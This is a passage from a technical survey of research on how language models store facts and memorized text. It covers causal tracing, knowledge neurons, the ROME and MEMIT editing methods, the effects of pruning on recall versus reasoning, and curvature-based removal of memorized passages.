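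Meng and colleagues tested this on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. When the researchers held the MLP outputs at their noisy values, restoring vectors in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, so that effect must depend on how the MLP layers above them process the name. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers take in the name and add the subject's properties, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

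Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, had already claimed to locate facts much more precisely, tracing each one to a handful of neurons. They used BERT-base, a model that fills in blanks, which has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. They gave it "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, raised one neuron's activity from zero to its normal value in 20 steps, and added up the estimated effect of each step on the probability of "Dublin". They kept the neurons that had a high total for most wordings of the same fact.

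This gave an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, over 27,738 facts. That average means little, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the cutoff for each relation until the average fell between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with different relations shared 0.09 neurons on average, while two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. The neurons affect the answer, but most of the probability remains without them, so other parts of the model must contribute too.

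### Writing a new fact

Meng and colleagues tested their account by changing facts. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of one MLP layer as the linear associative memory W described earlier. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it first needs a key k\*. This is the average input to that matrix at the last token of "Space Needle", taken over many short random texts that end with the name. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it, while changing as little as possible what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the matrix to

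Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The difference v\* − Wk\* is the value needed for the new fact minus the old matrix's output for the key k\*. C is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys already in use, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by the inverse of C shifts the edit away from directions common among those keys.

In the earlier example with two capitals, W had the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the key for France, (1, 0), gave 1 for Paris and 0.6 for Rome. To make Rome the capital of France, suppose we want that key to give 0 for Paris and 1 for Rome. Then Λ is (−1, 0.4), C⁻¹k\* is (1, −0.75), and the new rows are (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.5). France now gives (0, 1), while Italy's key, (0.6, 0.8), still gives 0.6 for Paris and 1 for Rome. The edit gives France exactly the intended scores and leaves Italy's unchanged, but it changes all four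 weights. If the memory also holds Lazio, three keys share two dimensions, and no direction is specific to France. The edit then changes Italy's scores by 60% as much as it changes France's.

The edits worked well. Meng and colleagues wrote false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time, for 7,500 test cases. The new answer became more probable than the true one for 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of rephrased ones. On similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, the model preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, a mistake it had also made before the edit.

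ROME deteriorates when someone uses it repeatedly. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it performed well for up to 10 edits but got worse from 32. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, therefore developed MEMIT, which writes thousands of facts at once and spreads them over layers 3 to 8. The lowest of these six layers makes a sixth of the change needed, the next makes a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last makes up the rest. The change to each matrix is

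Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, R contains the old matrix's errors on them, and C₀ represents the old keys. Giving C₀ more weight preserves the old facts better but stores the new ones less exactly.

| After 10,000 false facts written with MEMIT | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| New answer preferred, edited prompts | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| New answer preferred, rephrased prompts | 88.6% | 82.2% |
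| Right answer preferred, similar subjects | 73.7% | 70.8% |
| Same measure before editing | 83.5% | 81.6% |

So the new facts behave much like entries in a table, although writing 10,000 of them lowers scores on similar facts by about ten points. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when edits are made one after another, ROME and MEMIT both increasingly disturb other facts and erase earlier edits. MEMIT erased just over a third as many of its earlier edits as ROME did. An associative memory with overlapping keys would produce this kind of interference, though errors in the editing methods may cause some of it.

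*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to identify which layer was edited when ROME was used to insert a fact, based on the simple pattern that the edit leaves in the matrix. But this works because ROME makes one isolated change to one layer. Training makes an enormous number of overlapping changes in every layer, so the method doesn't help to find facts that the model learned during training.

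### Why a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was

Meng and colleagues saw ROME's success as support for their account of where models store facts, partly because edits generalized best in the middle layers that tracing had identified on average. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether, for individual facts, the layers identified by tracing were also the best ones to edit. For 652 facts that GPT-J answers correctly, they measured the fraction of the lost probability that returned when they restored the MLP outputs of the five layers around each of several layers. They also measured how far a ROME edit at each of those layers moved the probability of a false answer towards 1.

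If a model stored each fact in the layers identified by tracing, edits should work better at layers where the tracing result is stronger. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Tracing located many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, yet editing the usual layers still changed those facts.

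The correlation is weak partly because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. However, Hase and colleagues found a similarly weak correlation with other editing methods, and when the aim was to erase or strengthen a fact. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some of them happen to do so. Because the layers' outputs add up, a large enough change at one layer can override the contributions of several others. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact. Writing a fact into a layer therefore shows that the layer can affect the answer, but gives little evidence of where the model got the answer before.

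Finding the neurons responsible for a fact doesn't show that they store it as a table entry. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* applied the knowledge-neuron method to grammar in BERT and found one neuron for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron also made other plural words less likely, such as "two" and "several", which the search hadn't used. A neuron that affects so many sentences looks more like part of a rule than an entry for one fact, yet the method used to locate facts also finds it. The rule may be a loose one, since "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but doesn't have to, also became less likely. Switching off the grammatical-number neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices.

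The same paper found that ROME's edits are shallow. After an edit changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer when asked directly, but it continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada's federalist system of government". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. The paper also cites tests of whether edited models draw the right consequences. For example, a model edited to say that someone went to university at Harvard should also say that they went to university in Boston. Performance on such questions was about 50%, compared with 90% on simple rephrasings.

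These failures show that the edit didn't replace every record of the fact in the model. The model could still be using a lookup table, since a table could have separate entries for each wording and direction. Meng and colleagues had already noted that their edits work in one direction only.

### Different questions, different weights

If a fact is stored in one place, searches using different wordings of it should find the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this by searching for knowledge neurons separately for each wording of a fact. They divided the number of neurons found for more than one wording by the number found for at least one, so perfect agreement would give 1. In Llama3-8B, three search methods all placed 77% of the facts below the researchers' cutoff for consistency. Those facts averaged 0.03, and even the facts above the cutoff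 averaged only 0.16 to 0.19.

A noisy search would also find different neurons each time, so Chen and colleagues tested the neurons by erasing them. For the inconsistent facts in Llama3-8B, erasing the neurons for one wording scored 0.34 out of 1 on that wording and 0.04 on the others. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings together raised the score on other wordings to 0.40, but the score for leaving unrelated questions intact fell from 0.90 to 0.50. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, roughly doubled. These results support the idea that different wordings depend on different neurons. But erasure often failed even on the wording used to find the neurons, so the search probably found only part of what the model uses.

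Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) provide the most detailed evidence, using newer models, in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*. They varied the task as well as the wording. For the capital of France, a model might have to complete a sentence, fill in a blank, answer a question, choose from four cities, pick the city that is not the capital, or judge whether a statement is true.

The first experiment tracked when a model learns each fact, using 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B from different points in its training. If all tasks drew on one shared store of facts, a model that can give France's capital in one task should also be able to give it in any other task it has become competent at. In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable cases, the fact didn't carry over. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 50.3%. Facts that the model could already produce in its own words carried over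 more often than facts it could only recognize among options.

This result could also occur if a model has the facts in a shared store but does the task badly, since Elhelo and colleagues counted a model as competent at a task once it reliably answered 25% of the facts. So they also looked for the parts of the model responsible, in two OLMo 2 and two Gemma 2 models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

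For each pairing of a fact and a task, they trained a mask that selects a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons. The set had to meet three conditions:

- Removing it should spoil the answer to that fact in that task.
- It should carry enough information to restore the answer when placeholder letters such as "xx" replace the subject's name in the prompt. The researchers test this by copying in the set's activity from a normal run.
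- Neither step should affect the same fact in other tasks, or other facts in the same task.

They found such sets in every model. In OLMo-2-7B, for questions about countries' official languages, removing a set lowered accuracy on its own fact and task by 29% to 89%, depending on the task. Accuracy on everything else fell by at most 8%. Copying in a set's activity recovered between 69% and 102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholder. The researchers didn't let the sets for one fact share parts, but the sets barely overlapped even without this restriction.

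The search favors sets of parts that matter for only one task, so it would miss any part that all the tasks share. The results therefore show that some of what a model uses to recall a fact is specific to the task, but they don't rule out shared parts. The selected parts might only connect a shared store to the answer. Even then, the model had to learn a connection for that one fact in that one task, and the connection takes up weights just as a table entry does. The tests also covered only facts that the models already answered well in every task, which are probably common ones.

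Written reasoning seems to let a model draw on several of these sets. Elhelo and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B on questions about which country a landmark is in. Removing the task's own set lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly and by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Removing another task's set, chosen to do the most damage, lowered accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers but by 11% to 31% after reasoning. This may partly explain why the models Gekhman and colleagues tested recalled more facts when they reasoned first.

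Storing a fact separately for each task would also use more of a model's capacity. In the earlier estimate, 50 million facts filled 3.6% of the capacity of a model with 7 billion parameters. Six full copies of each fact would fill about 21%. Nobody has counted the copies, and partial overlap between them would lower the figure.

### Where recited passages are

To recite a passage, a model must produce many tokens in the right order, so one might expect the passage to occupy a larger or more distinct part of the weights than a single fact does. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small model with public training data. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 passages from that data, and it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 442 of them.

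They then measured how strongly small changes to each weight affected the model's predictions on a passage. Weights in many layers mattered, but the effect was more concentrated in the lower layers for memorized passages than for others. Retraining only the most sensitive 0.1% of the weights removed memorized passages more effectively than retraining all of them, and did less damage to the control passages. Retraining a random 0.1% didn't work. Replacing a memorized passage with a different continuation was harder than removing it.

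Changing that 0.1% of the weights may interrupt the recitation even if the passages are stored elsewhere. The component that stood out most was an attention head in layer 1 that attends mainly to rare words. In one passage, changing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, made the model get 45 of the next 50 tokens wrong. The head may help form the key the model uses to recognize a passage, while other weights supply the text. Other prompts had no single word with such a large effect, and on average changing a word disrupted memorized passages less than passages that weren't memorized.

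*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found, in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, that reciting a passage involves memorized abstract model states as well as particular tokens. If a model predicts the next word partly from general features of grammar and meaning, then it also uses some of the weights behind a recited passage to write new sentences, which makes separate entries harder to count.

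### Which claims hold up

Researchers can write a fact into a chosen place in the weights, and the edit carries over to most rephrasings of the fact but not to all of its consequences. It is fairly well established that middle MLP layers supply information about a subject in the older models that causal tracing examined. The neurons and layers involved vary with the fact, the wording and the task. The claim that a fact is stored in only one place has failed nearly every test. Edits leave the old answer intact in some other wordings, and models can lose a fact in one task while keeping it in another.

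Facts can still be separated to some extent. Elhelo and colleagues could remove one fact from one task with little effect on others, which is close to the independence expected of a table entry. A table with several partial entries for each fact, scattered across layers, would fit most of these results. But we can't count the weights for such a table one fact at a time, because a search starting from one question misses the entries that other questions use, and a successful edit may change weights that never held the fact.

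## What is lost first when weights are removed

Researchers can delete many weights at once and see what a model can no longer do. If each fact needs its own weights and a procedure needs only a few, facts should disappear first. Some experiments have found this and others have found the reverse, largely because they tested facts and skills in different ways.

### How pruning chooses weights

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, usually to make the model cheaper to run. Sparsity is the fraction of weights set to zero. The simplest method removes the weights closest to zero, but a small weight can matter a lot if it multiplies a large input. Newer methods therefore run a sample of text, called calibration text, through the model and record the inputs to each layer. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Accurately Pruned via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*,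 write the aim for each layer as

minimize ‖WX − ŴX‖², with at most S nonzero weights in Ŵ

Here W is the original weight matrix, Ŵ is the pruned one, and the columns of X are the recorded inputs. The aim is to keep the layer's outputs on the calibration text as close as possible to the original outputs.

Most experiments on this question use one of two pruning methods, Wanda or SparseGPT. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, then removes the weights with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.5 with an input of about 0.1 scores 0.05, while a weight of 0.2 with an input of about 2 scores 0.4. Pruning by weight size alone would remove the second weight, but Wanda removes the first, which changes the output much less. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes. Neither method retrains the model or uses information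 about whether a weight serves a fact or a skill.

### Evidence that facts go first

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned models with up to 33 billion parameters to find the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5% of its original level.

| What the model had to do | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|
| Answer questions from memory (closed-book) | 30% to 40% |
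| Answer with the relevant text in the prompt (open-book) | 50% to 60% |
| Give a made-up answer stated in the prompt instead of the true one | 70% |
| Learn a rule from 32 examples in the prompt | 60% to 70% |

In the last task, each example was four whole numbers and a label, and the model had to label a new set of numbers. Each labeling rule was generated at random, so no stored fact could help. Performance survived heavy pruning even when the lists of numbers were so long that the models could barely learn the rule, so the result wasn't simply due to an easy task.

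Smaller, unpruned models showed the same pattern. Going from 30 billion parameters to 13 billion reduced closed-book accuracy by more than 5%, while going all the way to 6.7 billion reduced open-book accuracy by no more than 5%. Jin and colleagues conjecture that the number of weights needed for facts grows in proportion to the number of independent facts, whereas a small set of weights can learn many different rules from examples.

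Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, pruned R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Sparsity | Closed-book questions (MuSiQue) | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Logic (FOLIO) | Timelines (Temporal Sequences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.0 | 63.3 | 78.8 | 100.0 |
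| 30% | 14.0 | 63.3 | 79.3 | 99.6 |
| 40% | 6.0 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 98.8 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 26.7 | 70.9 | 97.2 |
| 60% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 95.6 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.8 | 15.6 |

Closed-book accuracy collapsed between 30% and 40% sparsity, and accuracy on mathematics between 40% and 50%. But Zhang and colleagues observe that accuracy collapses earlier on harder tests, and the closed-book test was the hardest of the four for this model even before pruning. Its questions also require combining several facts, so they test more than recall.

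Rounding the weights instead of removing them caused losses in a similar order. When a method called GPTQ rounded each weight to 4 bits, the model's closed-book score fell from 13.3% to 10.3%, and its mathematics score stayed about the same. At 3 bits, the model lost about two-thirds of its closed-book score but less than a third of its mathematics score.

Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, appear to offer the strongest support. They fitted the results of pruning ten models to the formula

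score after pruning = original score × P₀ × (1 − r)^α

where r is the fraction removed, α sets how fast the score falls, and P₀ is a correction that improves the fit. For reasoning, α was 0.22 and P₀ was 0.95. For question answering, they were 2.42 and 1.45. With half the model removed, the formula gives 0.95 × 0.5^0.22, or 82% of the original score, for reasoning, but only 1.45 × 0.5^2.42, or 27%, for question answering. The researchers conclude that retrieving knowledge relies on less redundant parts of a model than reasoning does.

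### Evidence that skills go first

In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. When they used Wanda to remove half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, the model kept 83.7% of its score on knowledge tests but only 40.2% of its score on reasoning tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 19.5%.

The two papers' results agree more than their conclusions do. Both groups found that scores on PIQA, ARC and HellaSwag fall little when weights are removed, but Sengupta and colleagues count these tests as reasoning, while von Rad and colleagues count them as knowledge. In all three tests, the model only has to choose among given answers.

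The exponent of 2.42 comes from CoQA, which gives the model a passage and asks it to write answers to questions about it, so it doesn't test recall from memory. When Sengupta and colleagues pruned another model, GPT-OSS-20B, they got an exponent of 3.53 for CoQA but only 0.52 for CommonsenseQA, which is multiple-choice. Pruning seems to harm written answers more than multiple-choice ones, and their results are weaker evidence that it harms facts more than reasoning. Scores on CoQA also fell faster than scores on the open-book questions in Jin and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because Sengupta and colleagues included methods that remove whole layers or slices of them.

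### Choosing an answer and producing one

To choose the right answer from four options, a model only has to find it more probable than the other three, but to write the answer, it has to find it more probable than any other continuation. A weakened memory may therefore be enough for choosing the answer but not for writing it. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tests this with questions that a model could answer both ways before pruning. After pruning, the model often failed to write the answer but could still pick it out. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) likewise reports that pruned models often do well on multiple choice and retrieval but fail at generating text.

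Guessing also inflates multiple-choice scores. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge with four options per question, guessing alone would score 25%. The pruned Llama-3.1-8B fell from 61.4% to 40.6%, so it kept 66% of its raw score, but its margin above guessing fell from 36.4 points to 15.6, which is 43% of the original. On GSM8K, where guessing hardly helps, the model kept 25% of its score. Knowledge still survived pruning better than GSM8K performance did, but the gap is much smaller after correcting for guessing.

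The type of test may also explain a disagreement about which layers matter most for facts. Jin and colleagues found that removing 60% of a model's MLP weights harmed closed-book answers more than removing 60% of its attention weights. Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Compression*, found that attention mattered more in similar models, but their tests offered only two options per question. When they tested older models such as BERT on filling in missing facts, removing MLP weights did more harm. These results don't show that an individual MLP weight matters more for facts, because MLP layers have more weights, so removing the same percentage removes more weights.

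### An order that reverses

In *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) found both orders of loss within the same models. They reduced the number of experts used for each token in nine mixture-of-experts models, without changing any weights. One of these models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 128 experts in each layer and normally uses eight of them for each token.

| Experts used per token | Multiple-choice knowledge | The same, above guessing | Mathematics and code |
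|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97.5% | 95% | at least 100% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% | 98% |
| 3 | 80% | 61% | 74% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 21% | 13.5% |

Each figure is the share of the original score that the model kept. The "above guessing" column subtracts the score expected from guessing, which is about 25% on three of the knowledge tests and 50% on the fourth.

With five or six experts, the model lost more on knowledge than on mathematics and code. With two, it kept 60.4% of its knowledge score but only 13.5% of its score on mathematics and code. The deepest cuts also hurt mathematics and code most in eight of the nine models. However, guessing explains much of this apparent reversal, because guessing alone would preserve half of the knowledge score. Once we correct for guessing, the model still keeps less of its knowledge score than of its mathematics and code score with three experts, and only modestly more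 with two.

This experiment skips experts for individual tokens without removing any weights, so an expert skipped for one token remains available for the next. The results therefore measure how much computation each token needs, not how many weights it takes to store the facts.

### Long answers and arithmetic

Chen and colleagues attribute the sharp fall in mathematics and code to errors that build up over long answers. Each step becomes part of the text the model works from, so one mistake can spoil everything after it. Suppose an answer takes 200 steps and the model gets each step right 99.9% of the time. If errors are independent and any error makes the answer wrong, the model answers correctly 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, of the time. If pruning lowers the reliability of each step to 99%, that falls to 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The same pruning would lower accuracy on a one-step question by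 only 0.9 percentage points.

A large drop on long problems can therefore result from little damage to each step. If every GSM8K problem took five steps, the fall from 76.8% to 19.5% would mean that reliability per step fell from 95% to 72%. That is a loss of about a quarter, while the same model lost 57% on MMLU after allowing for guessing. On this rough estimate, pruning damaged factual recall more than it damaged each step of reasoning.

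Real models don't fail quite as this calculation assumes. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had solved before pruning. Raising the model's sparsity from 50% to 60% increased the share of answers it never finished from 3.8% to 16.8%, while wrong answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. At 60% sparsity, about 41% of the unfinished answers already contained the right result, typically near the beginning, but the model kept repeating itself. A higher length limit rarely helped. Much of what looks like lost reasoning at this sparsity is therefore a failure to stop, although small errors that build up may help cause the repetition.

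Mathematics also depends on arithmetic, which language models seem to carry out partly with narrow rules and stored combinations such as 6 + 9. Pruning could damage these and leave more general reasoning intact. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' results, in which performance on logic and timeline tasks, which need little arithmetic, survived at sparsities where the mathematics score fell to zero. But the mathematics problems were also harder, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to arithmetic.

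### The effect of calibration text

Which abilities survive also depends on the text used to choose which weights to remove. Lucas and colleagues pruned the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to 50% sparsity using three kinds of calibration text. Its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 93.6% to 74.4% with ordinary web text, 81.2% with mathematics questions, and 90.0% with mathematics questions plus the model's own written reasoning.

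Von Rad and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B. After pruning with SparseGPT, the model scored 36.9% on GSM8K when the pruning was calibrated on web text and 55% when it was calibrated on text from mathematics and science problems, and its knowledge scores held up. They suggest that developers have tuned pruning methods for multiple-choice knowledge tests because those are the tests developers usually report.

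The choice also matters when researchers remove whole layers. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model that lost two layers kept between 69% and 95% of its score on a programming test, depending on how the researchers chose the layers. So a loss at 50% sparsity doesn't show that the ability needed more than half of the weights, because removing a different half might have preserved it.

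### What a harmless deletion means

A weight that can be removed without harm may be redundant, but it didn't necessarily belong to an algorithm. The network of a million weights described earlier has a wasteful adder of 600,000 weights and a telephone directory of 400,000. If the adder could work just as well with 100,000, someone could delete half of the network without causing any wrong answers. If the directory is tightly packed, almost any deletion there would lose an extension. Spreading deletions evenly over the network would therefore harm the directory first, although it takes up less than half of the weights. If the directory instead took up 900,000 weights because it held several copies of every extension, the same deletions could leave every extension recoverable.

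Pruning thus measures how many weights a model can lose before an ability suffers, and it can show that the remaining weights are sufficient. Jin and colleagues' models could learn rules from examples with 60% of the weights in their attention and MLP layers set to zero, so the other 40% were enough, at least after SparseGPT had adjusted them. This doesn't show that the missing 60% held facts, since about half of that 60% could be removed before closed-book answers got much worse.

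Retraining makes it even harder to infer how many weights the facts need. Von Rad and colleagues also tested Minitron-Depth, a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose developers removed half of the model and then trained the rest to imitate the original. It scored only 30.0% on GSM8K but 60.9% on MMLU, almost the same as the full model's 61.4%. Removing half the weights with SparseGPT and not retraining left an MMLU score of 48.3%. The smaller model may have relearned some facts during the extra training, but its weights evidently had room for them.

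We also can't convert lost accuracy into a number of weights, because some weights matter far more than others. Zhang and colleagues rounded a single matrix in the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter model to 3 bits. The matrix holds 0.7% of the model's weights, but average accuracy on their three reasoning tests fell by 16.3 points.

Whether a weight counts as redundant also depends on the test. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) describes removing attention heads that contributed little to performance on a language-modelling test. The models did about as well on that test as before, and sometimes better, but recited far fewer passages from their training text, so the heads that seemed redundant had been helping them recite. In GPT-2 XL, removing heads at random reduced recitation even more, but it also damaged language modelling, raising perplexity from about 10 to 147.

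The better-supported conclusion is that answering from memory tolerates less pruning than using information in the prompt. Jin and colleagues tested both with similar questions that required written answers, which avoids the main problem with comparing multiple-choice knowledge questions to long mathematics problems. The result fits the idea that each additional fact requires more capacity. To measure what share of a model the facts occupy, researchers need to remove something more specific, such as directions in which the loss has low curvature or a lookup table that the designers built in, rather than the weights that matter least on a sample of text.

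## Separating rarely used from widely used directions in the weights

If facts and procedures share the same weights, deleting weights one at a time can't separate them. In the small matrix that stored two capitals, for example, changing one fact altered all four weights. Researchers can instead remove a direction, a pattern of change that moves all of a matrix's weights in fixed proportions. Merullo and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire measured the curvature of the loss to find directions that OLMo 2 7B needs for reciting memorized text but for little else.

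### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Once training has brought the loss to a minimum, moving the weights a small distance t in a direction with curvature c raises the loss by ½ct². *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, 2024) proposed that the curvature of the loss around a training example measures how far a network has memorized it, with higher curvature meaning more memorization. A memorized answer depends on exact details, so a small disturbance can spoil it.

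Averaging over many examples reverses this relationship. Suppose a network has learned 100 examples. Every example's loss has a curvature of 1 along one shared direction. Each example also has a private direction, along which its own loss has a curvature of 10 and the other 99 losses don't change.

| Move a distance of 1 along | Examples affected | Rise in each one's loss | Rise in average loss | Average curvature |
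|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shared direction | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One private direction | 1 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Each example's loss is ten times as sensitive to its private direction as to the shared one, but the average loss is only a tenth as sensitive to any one private direction as to the shared one. Each private direction therefore looks unimportant on its own, although moving along all 100 would raise the average loss by 5. A language model hasn't memorized most of the text it processes, so removing many private directions at once should impair its recitation of memorized text and do much less harm to everything else.

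### Sorting the contents of a matrix

One gate matrix in OLMo 2 7B has 45 million weights, and a full description of its curvature would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ numbers. Merullo and colleagues therefore used K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which needs only 138 million.

Let a be the vector that enters a weight matrix W at some position in the text, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that comes out. Adding a little of the matrix uvᵀ to W changes the loss at a rate of (u · g)(v · a). The average square of this rate over many positions approximates the curvature along uvᵀ, provided the loss is calculated for tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. K-FAC treats the two factors as independent, so the average of their product becomes a product of averages:

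curvature along uvᵀ ≈ average of (u · g)² × average of (v · a)²

The first average depends only on the matrix G, the average of ggᵀ, and the second only on A, the average of aaᵀ. Merullo and colleagues estimated both from about 20 million tokens of the kind of text the model had trained on. They then found the eigenvectors of each matrix, which are perpendicular directions with a number, the eigenvalue, for how strongly the data varies along each. If uᵢ is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λᵢ, and vⱼ is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μⱼ, the curvature along uᵢvⱼᵀ is λᵢμⱼ. The weight matrix is a sum of such components:

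W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The edit ranks the components by λᵢμⱼ, keeps them from the top down until they account for a chosen fraction of the total curvature, and sets the remaining Cᵢⱼ to zero. Suppose G has eigenvalues 9 and 1, and A has eigenvalues 8 and 2. The four products are 72, 18, 8 and 2. A 60% threshold then keeps only the first component, which accounts for 72% of the curvature.

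### What the edit removed from OLMo 2 7B

Merullo and colleagues edited the gate and up matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60% of the curvature in each. They chose these settings by trying different layers and thresholds on 500 memorized passages, then tested the edited model on 500 others. For each passage, the model saw 64 tokens and had to produce the next 48 exactly. They also tested whether it could supply the last eight tokens of each of 512 memorized historical quotes, which were not used to choose the settings.

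The paper compares the edit with two other methods. BalancedSubnet is given a list of passages the model should forget and learns which individual weights to switch off. Singular-value truncation deletes the smallest components of a matrix without using any text.

| Version of the model | Training passages recited | Quotes completed | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
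| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular-value truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

After the curvature edit, the model needs about 0.26 more bits per token to encode ordinary text, so it had been using the deleted components for more than recitation.

Exact recitation is also a strict test, because a model with a 93% chance of getting each token right would get 48 in a row right only 3% of the time. Given the opening words of the first Harry Potter novel, the edited model inserted "London" after "Privet Drive" and then continued much as the book does. Changing the position of the prompt raised the average length of exact recitation from 6.6 tokens to 13.3. The edit therefore left intact some of what the model needs to recite these passages.

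The effect on other abilities varied widely:

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 95–106% | True-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a relevant article | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% | TriviaQA without the article | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% | GSM8K | 67.5 | 44.7 |
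| Memorized text | 3–16% | Training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 |

The two versions of TriviaQA give the fairest comparison between recalling a fact and finding it in the prompt, and recall declined more. On multiple-choice history questions, which also require facts, the score fell only from 34.7% to 33.1%, perhaps because a model with a weakened memory of a fact can often still pick the right option.

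Some of the reasoning results mean little because the unedited model already scored close to chance. It got 34.8% on puzzles about three shuffled objects, where guessing would give 33%. But the edited model also kept its score on puzzles the unedited model could do, such as working out who is lying (82.4% before the edit and 82.8% after).

Arithmetic got worse even when the reasoning stayed intact. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Its score on multistep arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%. The narrow rules that models use for adding may explain this better than errors that build up over long answers, since each rule applies to few inputs. Accumulated errors can't fully explain the drop, because the true-or-false expressions also called for written steps.

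Before any editing, the half of the components with the lowest curvature at layer 22 responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized passages than to other text, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to the other text. Tasks that relied more on the low-curvature half in the edited layers also tended to lose more performance from the edit.

### An image classifier with random labels

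A network can fit random labels only by memorizing them, because no rule predicts them. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with 86 million parameters after giving 10% of its training images a random label.

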